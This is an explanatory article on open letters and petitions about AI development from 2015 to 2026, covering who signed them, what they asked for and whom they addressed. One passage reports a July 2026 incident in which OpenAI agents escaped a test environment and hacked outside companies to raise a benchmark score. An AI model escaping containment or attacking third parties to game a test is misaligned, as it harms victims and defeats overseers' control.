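# Open letters and petitions on AI development: who signed, what they asked and whom they addressed

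## What an open letter is, and the first ones about AI

An open letter is a public text in which its signers make a claim or a request. Since January 2015, researchers, company executives, economists, trade unions, artists and public figures have used open letters to argue about how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence (AI), who should control it, who should gain from it, and whether anyone should build certain kinds at all. Some of these letters are one sentence long, while one came with a twelve-page research agenda. Their demands, which are not always compatible, include more research, a ban on a class of weapons, a six-month pause and preparation for economic upheaval.

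Open letters are much older than AI. The historian De Baets (2024), in *Open Letters in Closed Societies*, collected 106 open letters by historians from 39 countries, all written after 1945. He defines the form by its two readerships, the political leaders or colleagues whom the historians address and the general public as "a silent reader". The addressee, the person or body that the signers ask to act, may therefore differ from the audience they hope to reach. On 16 September 2026, for example, 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, sent its president, Paul Nurse, a letter under the heading *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). Nurse does not run an AI company, and the signers published the letter the same day so that everyone else could read it too.

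Unlike an open letter, a petition goes to a body with the power to grant it, and its weight rests mainly on the number of signatures. UK Parliament's *Petitions* page defines a petition as a formal written request from members of the public for some action by the government. Another official page, *Petition Parliament and the government*, says that the government responds at 10,000 signatures and Parliament considers a debate at 100,000. Open letters have no such thresholds, which is one reason their organisers care so much about who signs.

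"Statement" and "pledge" are also common labels. A statement sets out a position for people to sign, without the form of a letter and often without a recipient. A pledge is a promise about the signers' own conduct. People use all these labels loosely, and "open letter" serves as the general term. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models of their time, published a text called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called it a statement, Axios called it a petition in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and the software developer Willison (2026) filed it under open letters in *Open letters about AI development*. It asks a government for something, but its force comes from where the signers work, so "open letter" fits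 better.

Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* is a petition in the strict sense. Visitors sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements, and a non-profit delivers the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The form includes a postcode field so that the signature can reach the signer's own representative. A text can also be both an open letter and a petition. Trade unions, religious bodies and campaign groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) as organisations, while Stop the Race to Replace Humans seeks a million individual signatures for it through its campaign page, *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026).

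### Five questions to put to a letter

Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, signed all the letters below from 2015 to 2018, and their demands range from more research to a refusal to build weapons. Readers therefore learn rather little from a famous name until they also know what harm the signers identify, what action they ask for, whom they ask, who they are and who organised them.

It is easy to confuse the harm a letter's signers fear with what they ask for. Someone who fears human extinction may ask only for research funding, and someone who fears unemployment may want a halt. Demands also differ in how easily an outsider can tell whether they have been met. The 2023 letter asking AI labs to stop training their largest models for six months is easy to check, because the labs either stop or they don't. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reproduces a July 2026 request from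 economists for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people. That request is harder to check because there is no particular day on which it will clearly have been met.

Organisers recruit the initial signatories before publication, and other people add their names afterwards. "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signers at the end of its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved. By 2 August, Willison counted 1,324. A letter that stays open for years can collect far more, and its organisers also have to check that the names are genuine.

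The organiser matters because whoever drafts the text decides what everyone else is asked to agree to. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier". Readers who took the letter for a spontaneous appeal by staff might weigh it differently if they knew about the company's involvement.

Three organisers recur. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, has run more AI letters than anyone else. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023 and delivers Team Human's signatures. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a university research centre, released the economists' statement on 13 July 2026. The lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton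 Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers and counts sixteen Nobel laureates among the signers.

### Two scientific models

Scientists were warning the public about their own discoveries long before AI. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists issued *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the text of which is kept by the organisation Pugwash. They feared that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They admitted that no expert would call this outcome certain, but argued that nobody could rule it out and that the people who knew most were the most pessimistic. The AI letters would also appeal to experts' worries about an uncertain outcome.

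The eleven signatories called on scientists to assess the danger at a conference, and on governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes. They thought a treaty banning the bombs would not be enough, because both sides would start making them again as soon as war broke out, but they welcomed one as a first step. Two of them, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and the geneticist Hermann Muller, had their reservations about the wording printed as footnotes.

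*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) is the other model, and it is narrower and more practical. Researchers had just learned to splice DNA from different organisms and copy it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In July 1974, the letter's eleven signers asked biologists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They wanted the deferral to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting within the year. They acknowledged that their concern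 rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the biologists' moratorium (a halt to an activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met) as "universally observed", although many scientists protested. About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided, not unanimously, that the work should go on under strict guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health issued in July 1976. The agency paid for the vast majority of such projects and could withhold its money from anyone who broke the rules. AI researchers have never had a funder with that much control, and by 2015 many of the best-known ones worked for private companies.

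### January 2015: a request for research

Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the first prominent open letter about AI, recommended more research to make AI robust and beneficial. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the institute, circulated it among the guests at a conference in Puerto Rico in the first days of January 2015, and the institute made it public on 12 January. In four paragraphs, the signers wrote that AI research was progressing steadily, that its benefits could include an end to disease and poverty, and that the field had so far concentrated on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose. Their stated aim was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to." They did not ask for a moratorium, and they mentioned harm only as "potential pitfalls".

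The letter has no salutation, but judging by its content, the signers were almost certainly addressing their colleagues, and perhaps the people who fund them.

More than 150 people had signed the letter when it was published. The association that represents AI researchers in the United States printed the text in its magazine, also under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). An editor's note there gave the number of signatures as nearly 7,000, and the total is now 11,251. The signatories include almost everyone who would be important in the later disputes. The three founders of DeepMind signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI. Stephen Hawking and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang also signed, and so did Brynjolfsson, eleven years before he helped organise the economists'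 statement.

The 2015 letter was signed by both LeCun, who has little patience with talk of AI catastrophe, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) to destroy humanity. Tegmark had set out to find wording that both camps could accept, and the result was mild. Heskes observes in *Open letter*, a blog post about scientists' letters in general, that more cautious phrasing attracts more signatories. The 2015 list is good evidence that the field wanted more safety research, but no evidence of how many signers feared extinction.

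The attached agenda, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) republished as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gives the specifics. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The short-term half begins with economic questions about which jobs machines will take over and in what order, how that will affect wages, and whether measures such as a basic income would help. (A team of economists and business leaders launched a letter on the digital economy that June, continuing a line that goes back to a 1964 memorandum on automation.) The agenda then turns to law and ethics. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark remark that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes.

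The technical part divides the problem of reliable AI into four:

- Verification asks whether engineers built the system right, meaning that it provably meets its formal requirements.
- Validity asks whether they built the right system. A robot vacuum cleaner with orders to clean up as much dirt as possible could tip out its container and clean up the same dirt again and again, meeting its requirement perfectly.
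- Security is about keeping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control is about whether people can still correct it once it is running.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document attached to the 2015 letter, discusses machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks only in its long-term half. It argues for research on such machines without claiming that they are likely. As with home insurance, a modest spend makes sense if the probability is merely not negligible, and few researchers would say with great confidence that it is negligible. The document adds that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. A passage near the end, by Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, discusses the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems, a fear that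 later organisers would put in the first line of their letters.

### July 2015: a ban on autonomous weapons

The agenda had treated autonomous weapons as an open question, including whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough for the ban some organisations wanted and whether such a ban could be enforced. Six months later Russell had made up his mind. According to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), a new letter was his idea, and he and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, presented it at the field's main international conference in Buenos Aires.

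The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, made public on 28 July 2015, concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. These include armed quadcopters that hunt for people matching some description, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, for which humans choose the targets. The signers argue that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need rare and costly materials, so once one major power pushes ahead, every other will follow. They predict that the weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The signers grant that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce casualties for the side that owns them, but argue that it would also lower the threshold for going to war.

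The signers wanted "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", but did not say who should impose it. Only states can agree to a ban on weapons, yet much of the letter is about the AI profession. The signers wrote that most AI researchers have no wish to build such weapons and do not want others to tarnish the field and provoke a public backlash. They compared this position to chemists' and biologists' support for the treaties against chemical and biological arms. The demand also depended on the meaning of "offensive" and "meaningful human control", and the January agenda had listed defining the latter as a research problem.

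Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford, reported about 1,500 signatures on release. A day later, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others. Part of the increase may reflect a difference in who was counted, if the first figure covered only researchers. The total has since reached 34,378.

### 2017: principles for the field, and a letter to the United Nations

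In January 2017 the institute held a second conference, this time at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. It wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the staff condensed existing reports into a list of principles, surveyed the guests beforehand, had small groups redraft the wording on site, and then polled everyone on each version. The staff kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

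The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are written as a code, with the word "should" in almost every line. Five principles concern research. One, for instance, says that teams developing AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety to win a race. Thirteen concern ethics and values, including privacy, human control, broad sharing of the prosperity that AI creates and avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The last five concern longer-term issues. They call for planning for catastrophic and existential risks (those of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Most of the principles are for researchers and the companies that employ them to carry out. Some also involve governments, such as the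 one on avoiding an arms race, but none asks governments to pass a particular law.

By 31 January, CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported more than 1,500 signatures. The total is now 5,720, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers. Signatories include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who later became head of Anthropic.

The 90 per cent threshold measured agreement only among attendees, though that agreement was impressive for a group that ran from corporate laboratories to philosophy departments. Hibbard pointed out in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that he and two colleagues had argued in 2016 for openness about what advanced AI systems are for, but were not invited and so could not press for a strong principle on the subject. Signers had doubts too. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed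 with the principle against assuming upper limits on future AI, but told the institute it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close. He was much more worried about job loss.

The weapons campaign gained a specific addressee on 20 August 2017, when founders and executives of robotics and AI companies wrote to the United Nations body that oversees the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, counted 116 signatories, while Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* page lists 110. Morris also noted that the letter was more cautious than its press release, which referred to an international ban. His headline followed the press release, and a reader who knew only the coverage would have been wrong about what the signatories had signed.

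### 2018: a promise

Unlike the signers of the other letters, those who signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* took on an obligation themselves. They called on governments to create strong laws against lethal autonomous weapons and, noting that such laws did not exist, promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. They invited companies and politicians to do the same.

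Tegmark announced the pledge in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reported that over 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed at launch. Google DeepMind and University College London signed as institutions. In the press release, Tegmark praised AI leaders for "implementing a policy that politicians have thus far failed to put into effect".

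That is a large claim for a pledge with no inspections or penalties. Still, a signer can break a pledge, which is not true of the other letters, including the one from January 2015. The pledge is also the closest of these texts to the biologists' letter of 1974, whose signers also began with their own laboratories. In 1974, however, every laboratory in the field held back, whereas an arms manufacturer that had never heard of the pledge could carry on as before.

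The weapons campaigners appealed to states, but in the other letters of these four years, researchers were largely writing to other researchers, asking them to study safety, accept common principles and refuse certain work. From 2023, the letters more often address companies and, increasingly, governments. In October 2026, Amprazis (2026) reported in *Συναγερμός από 400 κορυφαίους επιστήμονες* ("Alarm from 400 leading scientists") that 400 AI scientists had called for an international body to oversee the most powerful models.

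The table lists the main letters. Signature counts are from launch or shortly after, except those for two Future of Life Institute letters, which are later running totals.

| Date | Letter | Organiser | Signatures at launch | Demand | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial AI | Future of Life Institute | Over 150 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | None named; in effect AI researchers |
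| July 2015 | Autonomous Weapons Open Letter | Future of Life Institute, with Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh | About 1,500 | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | None named |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute | Over 1,500 by the end of the month | Adherence to 23 principles | Mainly AI researchers and developers |
| July 2018 | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | Future of Life Institute | 2,400 people and over 160 organisations | Refusal to help make or use such weapons; laws against them | The signers themselves; governments |
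| March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 (later total) | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Center for AI Safety | Over 350 | Treatment of extinction risk from AI as a global priority | None named |
| June 2024 | A Right to Warn about Advanced AI | Current and former AI company employees | 13 | Protection for staff who raise concerns about risk | AI companies |
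| October 2024 | Statement on AI Training | Ed Newton-Rex, composer | Over 10,000 | An end to unlicensed use of creative works for training AI | None named |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | 134,015 (later total) | A prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | None named |
| March 2026 | The Pro-Human AI Declaration | Coalition including the Future of Life Institute | A coalition of organisations | Human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, no race to superintelligence | Governments and technology companies |
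| 13 July 2026 | We Must Act Now | Four economists; released by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Hundreds, including 16 Nobel laureates | Study of the economics of transformative AI; incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer it | Economists, policymakers and technology leaders |
| 24 July 2026 | Open Weights and American AI Leadership | Microsoft | 235 companies by 2 August | No ban or limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | US policymakers |
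| 28 July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Employees of frontier AI companies; OpenAI helped with the wording | 1,134 | Support for an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development | US government |

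## Letters that ask for AI development to stop or slow down

People can ask for a halt without believing that disaster is likely. They argue that a handful of companies are racing to build systems that nobody knows how to control, and that a company that stops alone will lose customers and investors to its rivals. Somebody would then build the dangerous system anyway, perhaps with less care, so a halt has to cover all the competitors at once.

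In 2023, the claim that competition stops any one AI company from holding back came mostly from outside the industry, but by 2026 the companies were agreeing with it. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that they believed the companies would like a pause themselves but might feel pressure to keep training larger models. Axios reported that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI firms to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. An executive risks little by calling for a general slowdown while nobody is slowing down, so their sincerity is hard to judge, though they are speaking about pressure they face themselves.

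The other argument concerns control. The 2023 pause letter said that not even the creators of the largest models could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them, and that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the risks are manageable. This puts the burden of proof on developers, much as an aircraft maker must show that a new design is safe before it carries passengers.

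An incident in July 2026 gave the signers a concrete example of their concern. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune (2026), one of the victims, Hugging Face, contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. A leading company had lost track of its own system for days, and the signers expect later systems to be much better at escaping.

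The 2023 letter also makes a democratic argument, which would hold even if the companies could prove their systems safe. The signers ask whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and say that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions.

### The 2023 pause letter, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The central request was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.

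The signers wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and six months was unlikely to be enough to meet it. The institute conceded this within days, writing that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and that the pause could help channel the political will for it. The signers had asked for a pause of "at least" six months, which allowed for a longer one, but they did not make its end depend on the protocols. A laboratory that stopped in April could therefore have started again in October before any protocols were agreed.

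The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" limited the request to a few companies and to the training of new models. People could keep using existing products, and most AI research could continue. But there is no agreed unit for a model's power. In its answers to critics, the institute referred to models "larger than GPT-4" and then suggested a third measure, the total amount of computation in a training run. These measures can rank models differently, because better data or methods can make a small model stronger than a big one. That April, Altman complained that the signers had missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed.

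The pause was also to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", but the letter did not list those actors or explain who would verify the pause or how. If the companies could not agree quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". The letter did not name particular governments or set a deadline for the companies to agree.

The signers also cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit growth in the computation they used. The signers replied, "We agree. That point is now."

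Much of the rest of the letter proposes regulation that did not depend on a pause. It includes new authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The fears it lists range from propaganda and the loss of "all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones" to the loss of control of civilisation. Although the letter belongs among the catastrophic-risk letters, someone worried mainly about employment could have signed it in good conscience.

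The signers cited human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, eugenics and research that makes viruses more dangerous as precedents for stopping a technology. In its answers, the institute added the biologists' moratorium of the 1970s. That comparison is the most encouraging but also the least exact, because the biologists depended on a public funder that could enforce the rules afterwards.

### Who signed, and how many

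More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported on the letter. They included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The institute soon counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories.

Some of the early names were false. Someone had shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters or opponents added the names of people who had never signed. The institute then tightened its checks and said that all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine.

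The Future of Life Institute's own page gives 31,810 signatures, but a total above 50,000 also appears in some sources, including the work of researchers who later interviewed signatories. The higher figure most likely counts everyone who filled in the form. The institute says it publishes a signature only after an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review, which could easily remove a large share of the entries. Nobody seems to have confirmed this explanation, but 31,810 is the better number to quote because it counts only names that staff have reviewed.

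Not everyone who shared the signers' fear signed. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the letter did not go far enough and that the halt should be indefinite, since learning to align such systems with human aims might take decades. Bill Gates declined for nearly the opposite reason, and doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. (Some ethics researchers rejected the letter's whole picture of the danger.)

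### The 2025 statement: a ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal was much shorter, and the prohibition it asked for had no expiry date. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place at least until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in". TIME reported at the launch that the organisers started a new campaign because they thought superintelligence could arrive in as little as one or two years.

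The institute has used several definitions of the systems it wants prohibited. The preamble concerns systems that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates to March 2026, refers to "most cognitive tasks", while TIME attributed to the organisers a definition based on "all useful tasks". The differences matter because a system could outperform everyone at most cognitive tasks and still do very badly at others, and a company that wanted to continue development would point this out.

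The scientific condition requires a consensus that development *will be done* safely, so it covers the people doing the work as well as their methods. A scientist could accept that a safe design exists and still withhold agreement because a company in a hurry might not follow it. The signers do not say whose consensus counts. A survey of all AI researchers might give different results from one of safety specialists, and many of the best-informed people work for companies with money at stake.

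It is also unclear what evidence could convince the doubters, since nobody can test a superintelligence before building one. In a comment released with the statement, Bengio argued that scientists must first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". On that view, the assurance would have to come from the system's design rather than from testing.

Public buy-in is easier to measure, but the signers set no threshold and do not say which public they mean. The institute commissioned an American poll in which 64 per cent thought superintelligence should not be developed until it was provably safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached that figure by subtracting the 5 per cent who supported fast, unregulated development, which counts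 undecided respondents as opponents. Even a large American majority could not consent for people in other countries, who would face the same danger.

No existing body is responsible for declaring that either condition has been met. In practice, whichever government imposed the prohibition would decide when to lift it, perhaps after advice from a scientific panel and a vote in its legislature. The conditions are also a minimum. The signers want the ban "not lifted before" they are met, which does not require anyone to lift it afterwards.

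The signers read the sentence differently. Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety used the word "moratorium" in its newsletter, and the blogger thezvi stressed the words "For Now" in the title of his post, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A halt until stated conditions are met is a moratorium by most definitions, though this one could be permanent if scientists never agreed.

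The organisers kept the text short to attract people who agree on little else, and they succeeded. More than 700 people signed before the launch. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry, Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, signed, and so did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under both George W. Bush and Obama, also signed. One serving OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, signed, and nine months later he and more than a thousand others signed "Pacing the Frontier".

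The organisers hoped this breadth would create what they call common knowledge, meaning that people who oppose a rush to superintelligence would know how many others also oppose it. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told TIME that "the beliefs are already there" but that people do not feel free to voice them. The statement was therefore partly addressed to people who had not yet signed.

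By the end of October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had reported almost 65,000 signatures on the statement. The statement's website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters shows 134,015. The higher count dates from March 2026 or later, because the list also includes a declaration from that month. The lower count is close to the October total and is probably an earlier snapshot. That makes 134,015 the latest figure, though the institute has not explained the difference.

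### Taking the demand to legislators and voters

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, asks elected politicians and members of the House of Lords to sign its short *Campaign Statement*. The British version begins with warnings about extinction from Nobel laureates and AI executives, and adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", while specialised AI benefits growth and public services. It ends by urging the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

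The statement asks for regulation, so a politician could sign it without wanting to ban anything. Yet ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign's home page, calls for prohibiting superintelligence and counts more than 125 British lawmakers as supporters of its "superintelligence campaign". *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the same 125 as backing formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. The number is solid evidence that many British politicians take extinction risk seriously, but much weaker evidence that they would vote for a ban.

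The UK lawmakers who support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as both Houses at Westminster. They come from different parties, ranging from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservative Desmond Swayne, and include a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne. In Canada, more than 30 lawmakers have joined. The German version is bolder and asks for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. Its page still names Canada as the country that should negotiate the regime, evidently a leftover from the Canadian version.

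Alex Sobel, a Labour MP on the British list, has since introduced a bill that does contain a ban. ControlAI wrote the text with help from a parliamentary lawyer, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes it as a first step towards an international agreement. The bill would create criminal offences, restrict precursors to superintelligence and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Private member's bills like this one very rarely become law.

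*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill proposed by Sanders and Casar on 23 September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Companies that break the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the ban as permanent, which makes it stricter than the 2025 statement. It also reported that several current employees of AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

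Team Human's petition for a global slowdown, also from 2026, is meant for voters. Its signers declare that "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it", and the Center for AI Safety promised to deliver their names in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. *#TeamHuman* features the video creators who lead the campaign, including the engineer Mark Rober, who has 83 million subscribers, and the science channel Kurzgesagt, which has nearly 26 million. Groups worried about losing control of AI had been courting creators for some time. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where creators who normally covered romance novels or tech tips got advice on explaining extinction risk.

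Together the creators have more than 300 million subscribers. That figure measures how many people the campaign might reach, and it counts people more than once if they follow more than one of the channels. The creators gave different reasons for signing. Joseph's Machines, a channel about elaborate contraptions, cited the July escape from OpenAI's test environment. Lindsay Nikole, a zoology presenter, signed to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos, who makes business videos, signed to fight misinformation.

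### How the demand changed

Between 2023 and 2026, organisers stopped asking for a pause of fixed length. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have ended on schedule even if AI had become no safer, while the prohibition proposed in 2025 would last until scientists and the public were satisfied. The later demand is much stronger in that respect, but it is easier for companies to accept in the short run because it covers only superintelligence. A laboratory could sign it and still train a larger model the next day, which is the kind of imminent work the 2023 signers wanted to stop.

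Team Human demands a global slowdown, which would affect the systems companies are building now but would not necessarily stop them. The signers do not say how slow development should be. On its website, the campaign proposes a system for tracking AI chips and an agreement between the United States, China and other major countries. It also endorses the prohibition on superintelligence proposed in 2025, so for its organisers slowing down and banning superintelligence are parts of one plan.

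The addressee also changed. In 2023 the signers asked companies first and governments second. The 2025 statement names no addressee, but it calls for a prohibition, which only governments can impose. Aguirre told TIME that regulation was necessary because of the "perverse incentive structures" companies face. ControlAI and Team Human appeal directly to legislators. This change follows from the argument about the race, since there is little point in writing to companies if competition prevents each of them from stopping.

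By September 2026, some world leaders at the United Nations were also calling for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls in *Statement* but added that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

### Whether a halt could work

Critics of the 2023 letter asked how anyone could stop at an undefined limit. The institute's answer is to limit the computation used in a training run. The great advantage is that a company knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts. But computation is only a proxy, and the same amount produces a more capable system as methods improve. Legislators have mostly instead defined superintelligence by what it can do. Sobel's bill, for example, covers systems able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" the human authorities. This definition is closer to the actual danger, but a developer may learn that a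 system has this ability only after building it.

Sanders and Casar use a broader definition, which includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already qualify, which would make the bill a ban on much more than superintelligence. The most workable approach is probably to combine the two kinds of threshold, using computation to decide which projects need inspection and capability tests to decide which must stop. Sobel's restrictions on precursors and the American bill's plan to monitor frontier systems throughout their life are both steps toward this approach.

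Even a clear limit needs someone to check that developers comply with it. Team Human's organisers reply that frontier AI needs specialised chips, which governments could track and guard as they do the ingredients of nuclear weapons, with a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison is partly sound, because training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, whereas the signers of the 2015 weapons letter feared autonomous weapons because they needed no rare materials. But weapons-grade uranium has few other uses, while the chips that train a forbidden model can also run a customer-service chatbot, and the two uses look much alike from outside the building.

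Open-weight models are even harder to restrict. Axios noted that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap and pushing advanced capabilities beyond any one government's control. A chip registry could limit the training of new models but could not remove the copies already on people's computers.

Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from people who want the option of slowing down. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote on its website that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". One of them, Shengjia Zhao, added that pacing works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". The signatories concluded that governments should build the tools. A sceptic could equally conclude that a demand to stop now cannot be enforced, which is currently true of a verified worldwide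 halt. A single country could still order its own companies to stop, and a US order would cover several of the leading ones.

Axios attributed roughly 40 per cent of the stock market's value to AI, so a halt would hurt many people who have never thought about superintelligence. It might also delay new medicines. The signers usually reply that the world can have useful AI without superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the 2025 statement, wants rapid work on tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". This is a good answer, but it is easiest to apply to specialised systems. The leading companies sell general models that write software, tutor children and help with chemistry, and each improvement in general ability makes those products better while also bringing superintelligence closer. A strict halt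 would therefore prevent some useful improvements even if every specialised tool remained legal.

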